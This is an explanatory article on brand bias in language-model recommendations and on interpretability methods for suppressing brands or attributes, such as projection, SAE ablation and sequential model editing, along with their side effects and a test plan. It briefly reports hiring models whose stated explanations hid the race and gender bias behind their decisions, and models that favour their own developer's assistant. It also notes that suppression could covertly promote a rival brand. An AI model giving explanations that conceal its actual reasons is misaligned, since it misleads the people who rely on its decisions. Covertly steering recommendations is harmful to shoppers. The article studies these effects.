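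A brand that models never recommend may still be well represented inside them. When Malthouse and colleagues described a typical buyer and their needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they borrowed wording from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman rose to 81% and L.L.Bean to 89%. An engineer who suppresses a brand therefore can't conclude that the suppression worked just because the brand is absent from ordinary recommendations.

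These results also suggest that telling the model more about the buyer is an easier way to reduce the bias. In the Italian audit, a brand ten times as popular as another got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. Adding three sentences about the buyer's circumstances lowered that advantage to between 0.80 and 0.89.

### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

In Parikh's survey of 102 models, most name Nike but recommend Brooks, which suggests that something other than fame decides many recommendations. The survey covers 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Each model had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one. In a fourth version, the model gave a recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

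| Request | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the most common answer differs from the most commonly named brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Pick one after recommending | 31% | 26 |

Models from different developers switch to the same new brand. They name Chrome but pick Firefox, and they also switch from Google to DuckDuckGo, WhatsApp to Signal and Walmart to Aldi. The brands they name are market leaders, while their picks are mostly smaller brands with a specialist following, plus a few premium ones such as Hermès. The brand a model names still appears on 83% of its recommendation lists.

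The real brand's 670 wins in the skincare test are consistent with this, because they were over invented names, whereas the models know both Brooks and Nike. Perhaps a model has to recognize a brand to list it, and something else then decides which listed brand it picks.

To find out where this preference comes from, Parikh used three series of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The first stage, pretraining on a huge collection of text, produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer questions. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. At each stage, Parikh gave the model a list of three brands and compared the probability of the brand that the 102 models usually pick with that of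 the brand they usually name:

| Model | Picked brand's share, base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

DPO had the largest effect in all three, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little. Yet the preference data contain almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs of answers for OLMo 3, the better answer recommended the picked brand three times and the worse answer once. These are too few examples for the models to have learned that Brooks beats Nike or that Signal beats WhatsApp.

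The same training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. Ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. DPO seems to have given the model a general standard for good answers, which affects its choices of both sauces and shoes.

Parikh suspects that this idea comes from the models that judge which answer is better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and DPO moved Tulu's picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14. A similar test on the two OLMo models found no clear shift, but their data did not come from a single judge.

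The evidence on training stages is limited because all three series come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. For OLMo 3 7B, the timing of the increase also depends on how it is measured. When Parikh used the model's written picks instead of its probabilities, the picked brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% with DPO, then to 42% with reinforcement learning.

If the preference is partly general, removing one brand would leave much of it in place. A model without Brooks would still favor running shoes that suit an expert's recommendation, and would probably recommend one from another specialist brand. Removing Nike would change even fewer recommendations, because most of the models weren't recommending Nike anyway.

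Other preferences seem tied to a particular brand. Before any preference training, Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Suppressing the representation of Firefox might well remove that preference. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for models from other developers. Suppressing the representation of Claude could remove this bias, but it might also make the model worse at identifying itself.

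### Where the lost recommendations go

When a model stops recommending one brand, others take its place. Suppose a model recommends brand A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. If A disappears and the others keep their proportions, each new share is the old one divided by what remains:

new share = old share / (1 − share of the removed brand)

B then gets 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%, C gets 30% and D gets 10%. B's share has doubled, although its products have not changed. The leading brand now has 60% of the recommendations instead of 50%, so they are more concentrated on the leader. An operator could use suppression to promote B without adding B's name to any reply.

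If each brand name were a single token, a token penalty strong enough to rule out A would produce exactly this result, because it leaves the ratios between the other brands unchanged. But even then, the overall shares may not scale evenly, because people ask different questions. Suppose the 50, 30, 15 and 5% are averages over two equally common kinds of request:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
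| Racing shoes, before | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday shoes, before | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Racing shoes, without A | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday shoes, without A | – | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Average, without A | – | 78% | 17% | 6% |

The shares scale evenly within each kind of request, but B ends up with 78% overall instead of 60% because A's recommendations were mostly for racing shoes, where B was the only alternative. A removed brand's share tends to go to its closest substitutes.

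A change inside the model could also alter the scores of the remaining brands. If A and B have similar representations, projecting out A also weakens B, and the gains may go to C and D instead. A general preference for specialist brands could send most of A's share to D if D is the enthusiasts' choice. The model might also recommend no brand at all, invent one, or describe A's shoe without naming it. These effects can change the shares in different ways, so an engineer has to measure the new shares rather than predict them from the old ones.

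### Removing an attribute and keeping the name

An employer who uses a language model to screen job applicants has a similar problem. The model should be able to identify the applicant, but the race or gender that a name suggests should not affect the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the influence of race and gender while leaving the names in the résumés.

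They first showed that telling a model not to discriminate is unreliable. In simple tests, the instruction removed almost all of the bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's public description of its company culture, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The biased models' explanations of their decisions never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

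The internal method starts with activations from prompts that differ in the race or gender of the person described. The difference between the two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length one. The researchers then find b, the midpoint between the groups' average readings along u, and change every activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other averages 2, b is 4. An activation with a reading of 7 loses 3, one with a reading of 1 gains 3, and both end up at 4. The rest of the activation stays the same. The program does this for race and gender at every token in every layer.

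The midpoint lies between two values that the model often encounters, whereas zero may be far from both. In early tests, setting the readings to zero worked for two models but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the remaining bias was below 2.5 percentage points in all four open models, and usually below 1. The average share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

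The method also worked when the clue was not a name. Karvonen and Marks took the names out of the résumés and added membership of an alumni group. The models then favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The same directions, calculated from artificial examples, removed most of this bias.

Hiding brand names has the same weakness. When Monaco and colleagues replaced all the names on a product page and asked which brand it came from, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time. The models were asked to guess, so they may identify the brand less often when they are only ranking products. Still, masking a catalogue doesn't hide every brand in it, and a method that works on the model's activations might catch some of the brands that masking misses.

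Attribute removal doesn't always work this well. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. It cut bias by about half and transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to reduce six models' preference for standard English over African American English, but one measure of that preference fell by only 7% to 21%.

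### What the equivalent would be for brands

Fame is the obvious attribute to suppress first. An engineer could collect descriptions of well-known and little-known brands with similar products and prices, find the direction that separates their representations in the model, and move every brand's representation to the midpoint along that direction. The model would still associate CeraVe with moisturiser, but it should no longer recommend CeraVe over an equally suitable product because the name is famous.

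On product pages, the models favoured real brands over invented ones, but not famous brands over less famous ones, so the direction should probably separate recognised names from unrecognised ones. That direction may be close to the model's internal signal for known names. Moving every brand to the midpoint of that signal could make the model hesitant about a known brand such as CeraVe, or make it invent facts about an unknown one. An engineer would have to test the model's factual answers as well as its recommendations.

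It is also debatable whether shoppers should want a model to ignore a brand's fame. Monaco and colleagues point out that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. If a product page doesn't state how long a pair of shoes will last, the brand's reputation may be the best evidence available. Suppressing a brand can therefore remove useful information about a product, unlike suppressing an applicant's race, which has no bearing on ability.

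Price is harder to treat as a bias. A shopper with $60 to spend needs the model to take prices into account, and removing a direction that separates cheap brands from expensive ones might also affect how the model processes the price on the page. The engineer would want to remove only a brand's premium image, for example by comparing brands whose products cost the same. The right correction might also differ between categories. In the study by Malthouse and colleagues, the models favoured higher-end brands of drills and hiking jackets, but they did not do so in every category.

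A brand's origin is closer to race and gender, because it usually shouldn't matter to someone who just wants good shoes. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that several models linked global brands with positive attributes and local brands with negative ones. There is some evidence that steering can weaken a model's cultural defaults. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), an index of how strongly a model's output concentrated on certain cultures fell by 84.7% after steering with SAE features. But steering towards Japan also made the output more similar to that for South Korea and China, so a change aimed at brands from one country might affect brands from its neighbours.

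None of these attributes captures the preference Parikh found. An engineer could try to isolate it by comparing the brands models pick with the brands they name, but 26 pairs is a small sample for calculating a direction. That direction would probably also include whatever else separates Signal from WhatsApp and Aldi from Walmart.

The closest test of removing popularity's influence comes from conventional recommender systems, which use a customer's past choices to predict what they will want next. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, trained an SAE on such a system. They created artificial customers who liked only popular items or only unpopular ones, and found the SAE units that responded most differently to the two groups. They then turned down the units for popular items and turned up those for unpopular items, which spread recommendations more evenly with little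 loss of accuracy.

Customers don't necessarily want a more even spread. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compared the popularity of recommended items with that of the items each customer had chosen before. In three of their four datasets, the system already recommended items less popular than its customers' usual choices. Recommending less popular items to everyone, as Ahmadov and Mansoury's method does, made the mismatch worse. Schirmer and colleagues' method adjusts the direction and strength of the change for each customer, and it reduced the mismatch.

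In 26 of Parikh's 42 categories, language models already pick a different brand from the one they name as market leader. Suppressing the effect of fame in those categories could move their picks even further from what most people buy, though it might be the right correction when a known and an unknown brand are otherwise equal.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have switched off a brand's features in a language model and then measured what the model recommends. Monaco and colleagues suggest looking for the layers where brand knowledge overrides the text of a page, but leave this to future work.

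*The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) provides the closest template, a test on a recommender system. It turned SAE features for topics such as hunting up or down in customers' histories, then measured how many of the top ten recommendations contained the feature. For each feature, it applied changes of the same size to three control features that were about as common and as active. It used only strengths at which the system kept at least 98% of its score for finding relevant items.

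A similar experiment on brands would need an open-weight model and a product category in which researchers can locate several brands. It would compare these versions of the model:

- the original model
- the model with one brand suppressed
- the model with every brand in the category suppressed
- the model with all brands moved to the midpoint between recognised and unrecognised names
- the model with an unrelated feature changed by the same amount
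- the original model with an instruction to ignore brands
- the original model with the brand names masked

Each version would do the same four tasks. The first is an open request such as "Which running shoe should I buy?", which shows where a suppressed brand's share of recommendations goes. This request makes little sense when every brand is suppressed or masked, because the model has no names to suggest. The second is a catalogue of identical products from real and invented brands, in random order. The third is the same catalogue with one product slightly better than the rest. The fourth is a product page shown under different brand names.

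In the third task, the better product should be only slightly better. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* that a large difference in quality can hide a bias, because a capable model easily finds the right answer. In their shopping test, the best product meets every requirement and each alternative misses exactly one.

The researchers would also need many answers. If a brand's true share is 30%, an estimate from 40 independent answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, too large to show whether B rose to 60% or 70%. With 1,000 answers, the error is about 1.5 points. The questions should vary, because repeating one question only measures how the model answers that question.

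If suppressing one brand makes it lose ties it used to win, the method has only reversed the bias. Moving all brands to the midpoint would succeed if known and unknown brands won equally often when their products were identical, the slightly better product still won when they differed, and the model still answered factual questions about each brand. The test with unequal products is essential because a model that picked at random would also treat identical products equally.

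## How much general ability is lost?

Removing one entity from a language model can barely affect its general ability, or it can leave the model unable to write a soup recipe. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the Obama neuron left the model fluent. In a smaller Qwen model, strongly suppressing three features at once filled some recipes with meaningless codes. The harm depends mostly on how strong the change is and what else relies on the changed parts.

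No study seems to have measured how much general ability a model loses when a consumer brand is suppressed. The evidence comes from experiments on hazardous biology, invented authors, edited facts and language in general. It is more useful for understanding how damage arises than for predicting how much damage suppressing a particular brand would do.

### What a neighbouring brand loses

How much Adidas loses when Nike is projected out depends on c, the cosine of the angle between their directions. If both have length one, Adidas's direction a has a part along Nike's direction n and a part along some perpendicular direction p:

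a = c·n + √(1 − c²)·p

Projecting out n deletes the first part and leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). The reading along Adidas's original direction falls further, to 1 − c², because the remaining vector no longer points the same way:

| Cosine between the two brands | Length of Adidas's vector that remains | Reading along Adidas's original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
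| 0.96 | 28% | 8% |

Negative ablation does more harm than projection. Multiplying the part along n by −3 subtracts four times as much as projection does, so the reading for Adidas becomes 1 − 4c². This is zero at a cosine of 0.5 and −0.44 at 0.6, where the later layers receive something closer to the reverse of Adidas.

Unrelated concepts should be affected much less. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and projecting out one shortens the other by about 0.01%. Removing 100 unrelated directions would shorten a typical vector by only 1.2%. The damage from overlap should therefore fall mainly on similar brands, where a broad exam is unlikely to detect it. Geometry alone doesn't determine how the model would behave, since later layers may still work well with a signal at 80% of its strength.

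### Brands that are also ordinary words

Apple is also a fruit, Shell and Target are everyday words, Ford is a surname and Amazon is a river. Capital letters help a model tell "Target" from "target", except at the start of a sentence or in a headline. They don't help with Ford or Amazon, because the surname and the river are capitalized too.

An edit to the embedding of a token such as "Apple" affects every meaning of the word. An edit in a later layer can be more selective, because attention has by then added information from context words such as "iPhone" or "orchard". However, the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in the early layers, and some related entities share a cell.

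Even after the model has settled on a meaning, it is hard to choose a direction that removes only the company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model uses three perpendicular directions:

| | The word "apple" | Technology company | Specific to Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, the company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fruit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the engineer subtracts the fruit's vector from the company's, the difference is (0, 1, 1). Projecting it out leaves the fruit's vector unchanged but shortens Microsoft's to 71% of its length. If the engineer subtracts Microsoft's vector instead, the difference is (1, 0, 1), and projecting that out leaves Microsoft's vector unchanged but shortens the fruit's by the same amount.

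The engineer could protect both by removing only the third direction. But the company would still be represented as (1, 1, 0), a technology company called "apple", and the model could easily infer which company that is. So for a brand whose name is an ordinary word, the narrowest removal may also suppress the brand least.

### Stronger suppression and several features at once

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) showed how the strength of an intervention affects both the target and everything else. They tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. One SAE feature activated on text about natural selection, and its highest recorded activation was about 11. They changed the feature's value while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

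When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model stayed more than 99% sure of the right answer. When they set it to around −20, almost twice its natural maximum in the opposite direction, the model became more than 99% sure of a wrong answer, while its predictions on general web text barely worsened. More negative values brought no further benefit and increased the loss on web text by several orders of magnitude, though it remained small in absolute terms.

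Removing more of the biology knowledge took 10 to 50 features. At a similar level of forgetting, this harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, the fine-tuning method, did, but it harmed predictions on web text less.

A later version narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) intervened only when a feature passed a small threshold. Their most aggressive method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, while RMU lowered it to 31.5%. But the clamping method also lowered accuracy on 725 general questions from 57.1% to 53.5%, or about 26 more wrong answers, while RMU caused no loss.

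Removing several features together can seriously damage a model, even when removing each one alone seems harmless. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B that concern philosophy, wonder and the model's disclaimers about being an AI. They then asked the model for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

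Subtracting 500 along any one of the three directions left these tasks intact. Subtracting 1,000 along any one of them broke the engine explanation but rarely produced placeholder text on other prompts. Subtracting 500 along all three together put placeholder text into 7 of 72 replies, including a recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". Changes along random directions that distorted the vectors by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 replies.

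The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features. None of the 360 replies contained the same placeholders, but 8% to 54% of them, depending on the set, broke down in some other way. The damage therefore depends on more than the size of the change, and disturbing directions that the model uses is riskier than disturbing random ones.

If an SAE has split a brand into several features, they might need to be suppressed together in this way, and testing each feature alone could miss the harm. But ordinary ablation is probably less risky than the experiment suggests, because the experiment subtracted a large fixed amount at every token, even where the features were inactive.

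### Errors that the SAE adds

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions adds error at every layer where this is done. For example, if the reconstructions raise the average loss by 0.1 at each of three layers and the effects add up, perplexity rises by about 35% (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35). Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this.

An SAE can score well on the usual measure of accuracy and still miss a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in a model's middle layers can lie along one direction. This direction comes from a few enormous values that have little to do with the text's meaning, but an SAE that captures it scores well even if it misses everything else.

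One SAE for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation overall but failed to explain 33% of the variation outside a single dominant direction. If 99.9% of the variation lies along that direction, an SAE that misses a third of the rest misses only 0.03% of the total. What the model has learned about a brand probably lies outside that direction, where errors barely affect the overall score.

The same direction can make a feature look important when it isn't. Removing a single feature from an SAE for GPT-2 raised perplexity by as much as 17%, but 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE. Delisle and Tan explain that several features can combine to rebuild the dominant direction while their other contributions cancel out, so removing one of them breaks the cancellation. A researcher who chose a brand feature by the damage its removal causes could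 choose one of these artefacts.

Excluding features that align with the dominant direction from the ranking mostly solves the selection problem. Training the SAE without that direction, then adding it back, also reduced the harm to the model by up to 44%. The misleading score is much less of a problem in the public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2, so it is worth checking whether a given SAE is affected before distrusting it.

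### Parts of the network that serve all text

Some components matter for almost everything a model writes. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for them with a test from neuroscience. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then ranked the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units.

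Setting the top 1% of these units to zero ruined the models' writing. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the same number of random units. Removing just 0.125%, or about 160 units in a model of this size, greatly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect.

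An edit isn't necessarily safe just because it changes only 0.1% of the network. The choice of comparison text also matters. Neurons that respond more to sentences about Nike than to lists of words may simply process sentences in general. Comparing sentences about Nike with similar sentences about Puma should exclude most of these general neurons.

The effect of damage also depends on where it is in the model. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed between a quarter and all of one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the replies for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to MLP blocks tended to make replies vague, formulaic or off-topic, while damage to attention caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms.

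Early layers were the most important, and damaging layers more than about 70% of the way through the network had almost no effect. This complicates removing a brand, because early layers are also where models seem to combine the pieces of a name. But these lesions were far larger than a change to one neuron, so they show where a model is fragile, not how much general ability a small edit would remove.

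In larger models, damage may not show until it accumulates. Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after ablating a single layer in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they zeroed a quarter of one MLP matrix in several layers, 41% of replies became repetitive. An engineer who edits a brand out of several layers should therefore test the complete edit, not just each layer separately.

### Long lists of names

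A company that wants to remove fifty competitors has to make many edits, and early methods worked badly at that scale. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly changed facts in three models and tested eight abilities, including reasoning, summarising and dialogue. Performance generally declined as the edits accumulated. With one method, KN, a single edit reduced every score almost to zero. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that models edited with two better methods, ROME and MEMIT, stayed fairly stable for up to about 50 edits before their general abilities deteriorated.

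*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains some of this decline. It links a model's general abilities to the dominant directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. In tests with up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' abilities.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, studied how far a model's weights can drift over repeated edits. The possible drift grows in proportion to the number of edits, t, with methods that ignore earlier edits, and at most with the logarithm of t with methods designed to protect them. Both kinds of method failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B.

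Their alternative keeps a running summary of all the edits so far. After each new edit, the weights are the same as if every edit had been made at once on the original model, so the possible drift has a fixed limit. On Qwen3-8B, as the number of edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.3% and accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

*FisherEdit* (2026) also reports only mild damage, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. But making all the edits at once may not always be safe. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, a related method, badly damaged performance on mathematics, sentiment analysis and logical inference. The experiments used different models, which may explain the disagreement with Liu's team.

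One brand can require many edits. Han's team used about 70 prompts to erase one person, so erasing thirty competitors might take about 2,100. The comparison with these studies is loose, because Han's method combines the prompts about a person into one edit, and most of the studies replaced facts instead of removing them. Still, an engineer with a long list should compute the edits together and test the model after applying all of them.

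### When the damage stays small

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the damage comes from imprecise features and excessive force. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, provide some support. They taught four small models about invented authors, then suppressed the SAE features that were most specific to one author. They measured how selective this was:

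selectivity = increase in loss on the target author / increase in loss on the other authors

A score of 1 means that everyone suffers equally, and a score of 6 means that the target suffers six times as much. SAEs with more features helped the larger models, but not the smallest:

| Features in the SAE | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
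| About 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

This seems to be because a larger SAE can separate the authors better. Among the features most relevant to the target in GPT-2 Large, the overlap between those active for the target and those active for the other authors fell from 90% to 47%. In GPT-2 Small the overlap rose to almost 100%, perhaps because the model itself doesn't separate the authors. No layer was consistently best, so an engineer would have to search for the best layer in each model.

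A score of 6 still means some harm to everyone else. The intervention also passes on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the model's activations, which may account for part of the loss on both sides. Real brands are probably harder to isolate than these authors, whom the models had learned about in one short round of training, because a brand like Apple is connected to music, film, law and share prices.

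The reply is therefore reasonable if the features respond to the brand and little else, the model represents the brand separately from its rivals, the intervention acts only where the brand is present, and its strength stays close to the feature's natural range. The last condition is hard to meet. Farrell's team found that merely zeroing a feature did nothing, so a mild change may be harmless because it barely removes anything.

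### Why an unchanged exam score proves little

Researchers often report that a model's MMLU score hardly changed and conclude that their edit did little harm. MMLU has about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. If twenty of them depended on knowledge of Apple and its rivals, and the model got all twenty wrong after an edit, its score would fall by at most 0.14 percentage points, which most readers would dismiss as noise.

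The edit by Han's team and the full EMBER method both hurt performance on related topics much more than they hurt MMLU scores. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, MMLU fell by about 3% of its value as the number of edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, while a score measuring whether other facts stayed unchanged fell by 22%.

Farrell and colleagues used an even less sensitive test, the MMLU questions on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. These subjects are unrelated to biology, which makes them sensible for detecting general damage, but they can't show whether the model can still answer harmless questions about biology, where the damage is most likely.

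A multiple-choice exam is also a poor measure of writing, because a model can select the letter B and still be unable to produce a coherent paragraph. The measured loss depends on the language test used. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing language units lowered scores on judgements of grammar and sentiment far more than on some tests of logical inference.

A large fall in the MMLU score is good evidence of damage, but an unchanged score mainly rules out a general collapse.

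### A test plan for Apple

A test for one brand should start close to the target and work outwards. For Apple, it could use these groups of questions:

| Group | Example | Problem it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| The brand | Which company makes the iPhone? | The removal failed |
| Rivals | Which company makes Galaxy phones? | Overlap with similar brands |
| The industry | What does a phone's processor do? | Lost knowledge of the category |
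| The fruit | What is cider made from? | Damage to the word's other meaning |
| Namesakes | Which record label did the Beatles found? | Confusion with another Apple |
| People | Which animation studio did Steve Jobs once own? | Damage to biographies |
| General ability | MMLU, mathematics and programming | A broad decline |
| Fluency | Write a recipe for tomato soup | Broken or repetitive writing |

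The engineer should decide in advance which facts the model ought to lose. "Steve Jobs co-founded Apple" is a fact about both the company and the man, so without that decision, a test can't show whether losing it is a success or a failure. The Beatles' label is also called Apple, so a model that avoids the word would fail a question about the label's name even if it still stored the answer.

The engineer should discard questions that the original model answers correctly only by luck. Farrell and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model got it right in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model. Each group also needs enough questions. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a one-point loss could easily be due to chance.

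Testing fluency takes more than a program that looks for repeated words. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified their three features together, a standard detector found no broken replies, although the variety of words had fallen to 35% of its normal level. Measuring how predictable the text is to the original model would not solve this, because repetitive text is easy to predict. It would be better to calculate the share of distinct words, compare it with the share in the original model's replies to the same prompts, and have people read a sample.

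The plan also needs a control that changes the model by the same amount in random directions. The engineer should record how much the Apple intervention changes each activation, then apply a random change of the same length at the same token. Projecting out a random direction would change the activation too little, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions it typically removes a component only about 1/64 as long as the activation. For an edit to the weights, the equivalent control is a random change of the same size to the same matrices. Testing around fifty random directions would show how much the results vary.

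Suppose accuracy on questions about Samsung falls by 10 points after the Apple edit and by 1 point after the random changes. Then the Apple direction probably overlaps with Samsung, and the engineer needs a more precise one. If accuracy falls by 10 points in both cases, the change is too large. Suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount is also a useful comparison, because disturbing any direction the model uses tends to do more harm than disturbing a random one.
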